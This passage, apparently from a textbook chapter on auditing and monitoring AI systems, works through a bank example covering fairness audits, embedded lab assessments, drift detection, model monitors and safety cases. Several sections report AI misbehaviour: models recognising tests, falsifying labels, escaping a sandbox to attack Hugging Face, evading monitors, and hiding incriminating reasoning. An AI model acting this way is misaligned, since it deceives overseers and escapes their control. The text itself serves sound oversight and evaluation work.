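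The paper overstates the reliability of black-box audits when it describes their results as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. This claim is reasonable for the loan screener, and the auditor can check it by resubmitting 500 old applications and comparing the answers with the bank's logs. It does not hold if an assistant recognises tests, or if a vendor gives the auditor a different version from the one customers use.

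Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both the company's model and the auditor's tests.

### Fairness audits and New York's hiring law

Auditors can often measure fairness between groups from decisions and group labels alone. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, relies on this. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and a summary of the audit is public. The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The four-fifths rule uses the same impact ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per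 instance.

The audit must normally use historical data from the tool's use. Auditors are not allowed to guess a candidate's race or sex, so an employer that never asked for them may have too little data and have to use test data instead. The rules require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify what the auditor should presume before testing. A significant result can only overturn a presumption, so if the auditor presumes compliance and the tool complies, collecting more data will never produce a significant confirmation. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Employers may leave out data from some periods if they disclose the omission.

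Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results found a reason not to publish.

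A lending law written the same way would be easy for the bank to satisfy. It could also let the bank decide that its screener only assists loan officers and so needs no audit.

### Robustness and safety need deeper access

A robustness audit can take far longer if the auditor does not have the model's weights. Attacking a bank's model on 1,000 applications, with 100 steps from each of ten starting points, requires a million gradients. An auditor limited to queries could estimate each gradient by querying the model once with the original application and once after changing each of the form's 20 fields. That takes 21 queries per gradient, or 21 million in total. If the bank allowed 10,000 queries a day, the audit would last almost six years. More efficient searches need fewer queries, but a program that proves a network robust needs the weights.

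Testing a model may not be enough for a safety audit. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra for three days and found that it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models also come too late. Some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and depend on the company's controls and procedures as much as on the model. The same is true on a smaller scale at the bank, where the danger of a fraudulent transfer depends on what the assistant's login can do and who reads the alerts.

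### Auditors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside an AI developer, with access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a study led by the research centre GovAI, describes the first two such assessments.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One could cause agents' activity to be misclassified and escape monitoring. METR described it as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester with only query access would probably have missed it.

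METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the other assessment at OpenAI in July and August. During internal testing, OpenAI's models had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six because they needed to clarify how the company had assembled the data and to request more complete transcripts.

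The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. The investigation is therefore better evidence of what the agents under investigation did in the transcripts than of whether OpenAI's controls were sound.

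Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its evaluators must make. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by a nonprofit research lab, with work starting in early December 2026. Its terms are less demanding than those Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Choice | GovAI study's recommendation | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
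|---|---|---|
| Subject | At least agent monitoring, agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training |
| Sources of information | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees who do similar work | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks |
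| Timing | Extra investigations after incidents or major changes | One pilot, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed beforehand | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | A report without results on internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions |
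| Escalation | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government | OpenAI executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Continuous inspection already exists in banking and nuclear power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps examiners on site at banks with assets above $500 billion, and each US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. The argument for doing the same at AI companies is that they change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a three-week review soon goes out of date. However, continuous inspection would require many more qualified evaluators, and inspectors who stay for years may grow too close to the people they inspect. Charnock et al. suggest having the inspectors' colleagues outside the company review the findings.

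Developers also have reasons to hesitate about independent audits. Evaluators may overhear commercial secrets, and a court can order a company to hand over an auditor's records, just as one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies can protect secrets by giving evaluators company laptops and checking their notes before they leave the building. But companies can't remove the legal risk without also removing the record that makes the audit useful.

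### OpenAI's programme and its critics

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

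Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) remarks that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

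Critics accept that the assessors are credible but object to how limited their access is. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

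The restrictions on conversations with employees could matter more than the short timetable. An employee who knows that a safeguard is often switched off can save an auditor weeks of searching, but may not mention it if the company has to join the conversation. Nightingale's researchers think the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo and Transluce can still explain publicly how the limits affected their conclusions, which should let readers distinguish an inconclusive audit from one that found no problems.

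### Laws and commitments

Three recent measures call for outside examination of the most advanced models, but they ask for different things.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Illinois's SB 315 mainly regulates companies' processes. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. The auditor could find full compliance even if the framework was weak, and an evaluator testing a model under the EU code could find a dangerous ability without learning whether the company follows its own rules.

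Under the voluntary White House accord, developers have until December 31, 2026 to hire auditors. OpenAI says its November programme meets its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. It is easy to verify whether developers have hired auditors by the deadline, but a signed contract does not guarantee that the auditors will have enough access.

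Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. This would help a buyer such as the bank, which can weigh a claim like "auditors found no agent activity outside the monitoring system in these three months" but learns very little from "the company passed its audit."

### Payment, selection and control over publication

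An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to soften bad findings. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Refusing payment removes one incentive, but an auditor may still hope to be invited to the next assessment or offered a job. US law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from paid work for a bank they have supervised. The EU's Digital Services Act stops an auditor from examining the same large online platform for more than ten years in a row. Similar rules for AI would shrink an already small pool of experts, so Charnock and colleagues put more weight on disclosing conflicts of interest.

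Choosing when to have an audit can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. If an audit presumes compliance, a screener with a true gap of 15 points passes an audit of 1,000 applicants per group about 26% of the time. If the bank privately commissioned four such audits on separate samples, it would have a 70% chance of at least one pass, which it could publish. Announcing each audit before it starts would make it much harder to publish only the passes.

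Companies may also influence what auditors examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible if a report would expose a weakness to attackers. But assessors who examine only the areas a company has chosen are unlikely to find problems it has overlooked.

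Companies can control what auditors publish in several ways. An exit clause lets a company block an unfavourable report altogether. Redaction is milder, and Amodei has proposed limiting it to matters such as security, legal privilege and trade secrets, so that a company could not remove a finding just because it looks bad. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits redaction similarly, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee, which can overrule managers.

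### Whether audits change what companies do

A 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three companies' commercial systems for classifying gender from images of faces did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' systems. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

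The comparison suggests that publicly naming a company can prompt it to act, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, and companies were not randomly assigned to the audit. The retest also used the same photographs, so the companies' systems may have improved more on that test than in general use.

There is less evidence on embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some of METR's serious findings, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to act on a finding. Companies that invite auditors in are probably more willing to fix problems, so these early results may not apply to companies that are legally required to take part. Audits may also have some of their influence through people outside the company. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much Anthropic had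 sped up its research with AI led to calls for new regulation.

The facial analysis case gives the bank a reason to insist on a published report and a second test on fresh data. Local Law 144 shows the risk of letting an organisation decide whether to hold an audit it might fail. The bank could remove that discretion by giving its board's risk committee, rather than the team that runs the screener, the power to choose the auditor and suspend the system.

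## Monitoring after release

Even a sound audit describes a system only as it was at the time. A year later, the bank may have different applicants and a new version of the screener, and the economy may be weaker, so the bank has to keep measuring how the screener performs.

### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

A test of the screener estimates its performance on one mix of applications and outcomes. That mix has two parts:

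Pr[application and outcome] = Pr[application] × Pr[outcome | application]

Data drift is a change in the applications the screener receives. If the bank opens a branch in a university town, it will get more applicants with short credit histories, and the screener may be worse at judging them. Concept drift is a change in the link between what is on the form and whether the applicant repays. After a rise in interest rates, some households that would have repaid a year earlier will default, although their forms look the same.

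People also adapt to the system. Applicants may discover that "consultant" scores better than "freelancer" and change what they write, and loan officers who used to question the screener may start approving whatever it recommends. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that feedback between people and AI systems can amplify bias. They also point to uses that emerge only after release, citing Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay.

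Finally, the system itself changes. The vendor may replace the language model behind the assistant, which could alter thousands of replies overnight. If the vendor announces the replacement, this is the easiest change to prepare for, because the bank can rerun its old tests before switching.

### The six categories of NIST AI 800-4

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, divides monitoring into six categories. For each category, the table adds an example from the bank and one difficulty the report lists.

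| Category | Question | Example at the bank | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of approved loans that customers repay | Detecting drift, and finding reliable right answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and slow replies | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often loan officers overrule the screener | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
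| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Letters with hidden instructions | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Whether refusal letters give the required reasons | A complicated set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether a neighbourhood loses access to credit | No settled measures of benefit to people |

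Fairness has no category of its own. Vadlamani and colleagues, who use the same six categories for audits, put fairness requirements under compliance and discriminatory outcomes under large-scale impacts. The bank should therefore name one person responsible for the approval gap, or two teams may each assume the other is watching it.

Some gaps affect every category. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and one workshop participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Organisations also share too little information. The vendor knows how it built the assistant and the bank knows what customers ask it, but neither can see the whole system. Privacy makes sharing harder because the logs needed to find a failure also contain customers' account details.

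The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

### Detecting drift

Drift detection compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the applications from the last test the screener passed. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reference applications came from self-employed people, compared with 38 of this month's 1,000. A permutation test, which is one kind of two-sample test, shows whether chance could easily explain the difference:

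1. Calculate the real difference, which is 1.8 percentage points.
2. Mix all 2,000 applications and deal them at random into two piles of 1,000.
3. Calculate the difference between the piles, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. Count how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

If both sets came from the same population, which application was in which set wouldn't matter, so the real difference should be typical of those that shuffling produces. Only about 2% of shuffles produce a difference of 1.8 points or more in either direction, so at the usual 5% level, the bank would conclude that its applicants have changed.

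The same procedure works for average income or any other summary. But if the bank tests 20 independent fields at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing has changed. Testing fields one at a time can also miss a change in the relationship between them, such as high incomes that now come with short job histories. To catch this, the bank can train a second model to tell old applications from new ones. If that model does better than guessing on applications not used to train it, the applications have changed.

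A drift alarm can go off even when the screener's accuracy has barely changed. In the earlier test, the screener was right on 70% of self-employed applicants and 91% of everyone else. If those rates still hold, the rise in the self-employed share from 2% to 3.8% lowers overall accuracy only from 90.6% to 90.2%. With enough data, even trivial changes set off the alarm. For example, a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% between two sets of 100,000 applications would be statistically significant.

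Missing a real change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If interest rates rise but loan applications look the same as before, tests of the inputs won't detect that more borrowers are about to default. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model is still accurate. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. A bank would do better to base its threshold on the estimated loss of accuracy, say 2 percentage points, than on statistical significance.

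### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

The figure of 90.2% is already an estimate of performance without any new outcomes. It comes from reweighting the old results to match the new mix of applicants:

estimated accuracy = average of w(x) × s(h, x) over the old cases

As before, s(h, x) is the score for case x. The weight w(x) is the current frequency of such cases divided by their frequency in the old sample. If the old sample reflected the old 2% share of self-employed applicants, each of them would get a weight of 3.8/2.0 = 1.9.

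Reweighting assumes that the link between application and outcome has not changed, so it cannot detect concept drift. It also assumes that the old data include enough of every kind of current applicant. If the bank had never lent to delivery riders who work through an app, no weighting of the old data could make up for their absence.

Another method estimates the repayment rate from the screener's own scores, so the bank can see a likely decline years before the loans are due. If a score is a calibrated probability of repayment, the expected repayment rate among approved applicants is their average score. Suppose that last year 800 of 1,000 approved applicants scored 0.95 and 200 scored 0.70, which gives an expected rate of 90%. If this year 600 score 0.95 and 400 score 0.70, the expected rate falls to 85%.

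However, this works only if the scores remain calibrated for the new applicants. If a recession cuts the true repayment rate of the lower group from 70% to 55%, the overall rate will be 79%, but the estimate will stay at 85%. Estimating accuracy from how often pairs of screeners agree has the same weakness, because agreement depends only on the forms.

The bank can't fully check any of these assumptions until some outcomes arrive, but it can look at early signs, such as missed payments in the first three months. If 3% of earlier borrowers missed a payment in that period and 6% of comparable new borrowers do, the link between application and outcome has probably changed. Rao and colleagues cite a call by Dolin and colleagues for more research on monitoring that needs few labels, because true outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable.

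### Testing continuously by betting

The bank could test the approval gap every month, because measuring it requires no repayment data. But ordinary statistical tests are designed to be run once. If the screener treats two groups equally and the bank runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new applicants each month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in a year and 95% in five years.

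Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that the bank can check as often as it likes. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets that the screener favours group A. The bank pairs each new applicant from group A with one from group B. Let a be 1 if the screener approves the first and 0 if it refuses, and let b be the same for the second. After each pair:

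new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(a − b))

The sceptic chooses λ, the share of wealth at stake, before seeing the pair. With λ = 0.2, wealth rises by 20% if the screener approves only the applicant from group A and falls by 20% if it approves only the one from group B. If both get the same decision, wealth doesn't change.

When the approval rates are equal, a − b averages zero, so no way of choosing λ gives an expected profit. Suppose the sceptic plans to stop on reaching $20, and the chance of ever getting there is q. Wealth can't fall below zero, so the sceptic's expected wealth is at least 20q. With no expected profit, expected wealth also can't exceed the original $1, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, under which an alarm raised when wealth reaches 1/α has a false-alarm rate of at most α, however long the test runs.

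#### How many pairs it takes

Take the screener that approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. In a random pair, the chance that it approves only the applicant from group A is 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.314, and the chance that it approves only the one from group B is 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.194. Wealth multiplies from pair to pair, so the useful quantity is the average growth of its logarithm:

g(λ) = 0.314 ln(1 + λ) + 0.194 ln(1 − λ)

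The growth rate g is largest, at about 0.0143, when λ = (0.314 − 0.194) / (0.314 + 0.194) ≈ 0.24. For wealth to reach 20, its logarithm has to grow by ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 3.0 / 0.0143 ≈ 210 pairs, though the actual number will vary by chance. With approval rates of 53% and 47%, half the gap, it would take about 830 pairs.

A sceptic who bets too much can lose money even when the screener is unfair. With λ = 0.5, g is negative, so wealth would tend to shrink despite the 12-point gap. Since nobody knows the best λ in advance, Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and adjust it after each pair, using the results so far. This takes some extra pairs, but it also lets the sceptic switch sides if the screener favours group B.

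The bank's criterion allows a gap of up to 10 points. To account for this, Chugg and colleagues subtract the tolerated gap from each result and play two games, one for each direction, with half the money in each. An alarm sounds when either game multiplies its stake by 40. Continuous testing detects serious breaches much faster than marginal ones. If the true gap were 12 points, the bank would need about 9,100 pairs even with the best λ. A gap of 25 points, which the auditor found among paper applications, would take only about 160 pairs if the approval rates were 62.5% and 37.5%.

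#### When the gap opens later

Suppose the screener starts out fair, approving half of each group for the first 400 pairs. A sceptic who kept λ at 0.24 throughout would typically have less than one cent left, and would then need roughly 600 pairs instead of 210 to detect a 12-point gap. The adjusting method avoids most of this loss because it keeps λ small while the groups get similar results. Chugg and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, their bound on the time to detection is the same as if the test had started when the gap opened. They give no such guarantee for a gap that opens and later closes.

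The researchers compared the betting method with repeated permutation tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Without correction, the permutation tests occasionally found a real gap sooner, but their false-alarm rates were roughly half or more. Halving the significance level at each new test reduced false alarms but made detection slower than with betting. By the tenth test, the p-value had to be below 0.00005. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded their permitted error rate, because shuffling the data is valid only if its order doesn't matter.

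The comparison covers only tests designed for fixed samples, so it doesn't show that betting beats other sequential methods. The more important result for the bank is that checking one of these tests every month is a mistake.

### Audits as continuous monitoring

Vadlamani and colleagues (2026) propose extending this reasoning beyond fairness by treating auditing as the monitoring of constraint violations under uncertainty. An auditor would keep updating the estimated risk of a violation as evidence arrives. The betting test already does this for one constraint, a limit on the approval gap.

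Applications arrive in an order that reflects the season and the economy, but many statistical methods assume independent cases from one unchanging population. Vadlamani and colleagues describe conformal fairness, a method for auditing group differences when that assumption fails. It builds on conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

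The proposal also has to deal with scope. If the bank promises only that its assistant is safe "within reasonable use", a program will usually have to decide which of 2 million conversations count as reasonable use, and its mistakes will become mistakes in the audit. Repairs are difficult too, because the bank can't retrain a model overnight after every alert. It could send the affected applications to loan officers while engineers look for the cause.

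This is a position paper, and most of what it proposes does not exist yet. The main advantage of the proposal over a yearly audit is that the bank would have to decide in advance how much risk of a violation it will accept.

### Model monitors for AI agents

An assistant that can move money needs a monitor that looks at individual actions. A model monitor is an AI model that reads an agent's log and flags suspicious activity, much as a model judge scores transcripts in a test. It can hold up an action until someone approves it, which suits large transfers, or review the log afterwards, which takes fewer resources but may be too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring in training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. An advantage of monitoring after release is that the tasks are real, so the agent has no artificial setting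 to recognise.

An agent's written reasoning can make a harmless-looking action easier to interpret. For example, adding an email address to a customer's file is routine, but a monitor has good reason to raise an alarm if the agent has just written that the new address will let a caller receive a statement without passing the identity check. But a model may leave out its real reasons, so monitors need to examine actions as well. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

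#### The base rate

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the assistant's actions is harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 10,000 of them.

Only 95 of about 10,095 alarms (0.94%) are real. At three minutes per alarm, staff would need about 500 hours to find the real ones, and they might stop reading carefully after the first few hundred false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000.

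A second monitor that checks only the flagged actions can help. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90 real and 100 false alarms remain, so 47% are real. The 99% is optimistic because the second monitor may well wrongly flag the same innocent actions as the first. If it dismissed only 80% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain and only 4% of alarms would be real. In both cases, the two monitors miss about 10 of the 100 harmful actions, twice as many as the first monitor alone.

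#### Layers of monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered monitoring process for the company's internal use of its models. Probes first read the model's activations. The next three layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, after which people respond.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes such a system in more detail. The activation detectors use little compute, so they can run on every word fragment the model produces. They pass possible problems to investigators that use more compute, which examine the agent's actions, available reasoning and whole sequence of activity for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.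 If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule treats an alarm as justified until the agent's activity is shown to be harmless. It makes sense when a harmful action could spread quickly, but it is practical only if the earlier layers have removed nearly all the false alarms. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs, although this varies widely between tasks.

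Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several gaps in the monitoring system as it existed up to July 21, before it was changed. According to Reuters (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

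A developer can also damage its monitor by training an agent until the alarms stop. The agent may have learned to behave well, or to behave badly without showing it in its reasoning, and the monitor can't distinguish the two. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, a "monitorability tax", to keep an agent's behaviour open to inspection.

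### Incident reports

Monitors look for problems that someone thought of in advance, whereas an incident report can start with a customer noticing something nobody had expected. OpenAI also looks for unexpected problems by having models read users' reactions for signs that a reply went wrong, even when the users don't realise it. At the bank, a customer asking the same question four times may be the first evidence that the assistant misunderstands a new type of account.

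Sharing these discoveries is difficult. Rao and colleagues describe several public databases of AI incidents, including ones run by the OECD and MIT, but each has its own criteria. Workshop participants thought that what counts as an incident depends too heavily on news coverage. They were also unsure whether to report strange model behaviour through the same channels as a security flaw. No central body receives reports, and a company that files one may get bad publicity and little benefit.

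Incident counts are therefore poor estimates of how often systems fail. If the bank received 5 complaints about disclosed files last year and 15 this year, the assistant could have become worse, more customers could be using it, or people could have learned what to look for from a newspaper story. The bank should at least record the number of conversations and how it learned of each incident.

Reports are more useful as a check on the monitor. Suppose the monitor had flagged 9 of 12 genuine disclosures that customers reported. Its detection rate is then 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 91%, so the bank should doubt that the monitor detects 95% of such disclosures. The bank should also add the three missed disclosures to its next round of tests. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal by Weidinger and colleagues to compare results from before and after release in this way and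 use each to improve the other.

### Late outcomes, missing groups and rare harms

The bank's remaining difficulty differs by objective. For the screener's accuracy, the difficulty is that evidence comes late. If loans run for three years, then in December 2026 the bank has complete outcomes only for loans it made by December 2023, possibly with an older screener. But it eventually gets outcomes for thousands of approved applicants, so it can find out how good its estimates were.

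When monitoring fairness, the bank has its decisions the same day but may never learn which groups the applicants belong to. If it has to guess, as in the earlier example where a 12-point gap looked like 7.2 points, the betting test needs about 580 pairs instead of 210. The bank could ask a random sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

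Severe harms may be too rare for any statistical alarm to come in time. An assistant exactly at the bank's limit would disclose about 20 files a year, or fewer than two a month. If that rate doubled, three disclosures in a month would not be convincing evidence of the change, even with a perfect monitor, because about 23% of months at the old rate would have three or more. Over a quarter, the bank would expect ten disclosures instead of five, and ten or more would occur only about 3% of the time at the old rate. By then, strangers would have received five more customers' files than usual. The bank should therefore investigate the first disclosed file on the day it finds out, although it can wait for a sceptic's dollar to become 20 before acting on an approval gap.

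## Building a safety case from the evidence

After a year with the assistant, the bank has test scores, a red-team log, an audit report and months of alarms. It has to decide whether to keep using the assistant, and no single result is enough for that. To write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, the bank has to explain how each result bears on the decision.

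### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Carmakers and healthcare providers later adopted them, and by 2014 about three quarters of UK military aircraft had one in a standard graphical notation.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant does not send money without a second signature". Evidence is a result or record, such as 3,000 trials without a failure. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, such as the trials' close resemblance to real requests. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework that gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two.

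Researchers began adapting the method to advanced AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts safety arguments into four categories: inability (the system cannot cause the harm), control (safeguards would stop it), trustworthiness (it would not cause the harm even if it could) and deference (credible AI advisers judge it safe).

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies. The safety cases in these studies usually make conditional claims, for example that a system is safe with text from authorised staff, and support them with tests. Many argue that a system is no worse than another one, without showing that the other system is safe or defining how much worse would be too much. If the bank let each version of its assistant fail up to 10% more often than the last, the failure rate could nearly double over seven versions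 even though each one passed. Many cases also do not state how recent, reproducible or independent their evidence is. At most 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring and to decisions after release. That share is only a rough guide to AI practice, because several of the studies are older work on safety arguments in general.

Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that AI developers tend to write the safety case after the model is finished. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument for their safety. The bank did not train the assistant's model, so it would have to get evidence about the model's development decisions from the vendor.

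### A case for the bank's assistant

The bank's top claim is that "the expected loss from unauthorised transfers by version 3 of the assistant is below $10,000 a year, as long as we use it only in text chat, for personal accounts and with its present tools." Three sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot send more than $5,000 a day from one account | The payment system enforces the limit, and testers failed to get past it in 60 hours | The assistant gets a tool or login that can change the limit |
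| It does not tend to skip the second signature | No failures in 3,000 independent trials | Signs that it can tell trials from real use, or a new version of the model |
| The bank would catch an unauthorised transfer before the money leaves | Two monitors check transfers during a four-hour hold, and both missed the same 9 of 200 planted ones | Staff don't answer alarms within four hours, or a fault switches off the logs |

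If people press the assistant to skip the signature 20,000 times a year, the argument runs as follows. By the 3/n rule, the assistant could give in up to 0.1% of the time, which is 20 transfers a year. The monitors miss 4.5% of them, and each costs at most $5,000:

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.045 × $5,000 = $4,500

With only 200 planted transfers, the monitors' true miss rate could be as high as 8.3%. The expected loss would then be $8,300, which is still within the claim.

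Anthropic's August 2026 risk report splits the risk from misaligned models in a similar way, into the chance of an event, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. In the bank's case, the 0.1% is the doubtful term. If the assistant detects the trials and gives in 5% of the time in real use, 45 transfers get through and the loss is $225,000. A claim may be true and still be what Seth and Sankarapu call "fragile", meaning that the structure of the evidence does not support it or that outsiders cannot reproduce the check.

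The payment limit does not depend on how the assistant behaves in tests, so the bank would be wise to base more of its safety case on it. A limit of $200 would keep the loss at $9,000 even if the assistant gave in 5% of the time, although customers would have to make most large payments another way. Lee and colleagues distinguish such outside limits from a model's own inability or refusals. An outside limit also still works if the bank changes models, as long as the new model gets no extra permissions.

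### Checks that fail together

Each of the two monitors missed 20 of the 200 planted transfers, or 10%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about 1%, or two transfers. If they always missed the same ones, both would miss all 20, and the second monitor would add nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate m and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

Pr[both miss] = m² + ρm(1 − m)

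With m = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The bank's nine shared misses, or 4.5%, imply a correlation of about 0.39, close to the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found between AI judges' errors.

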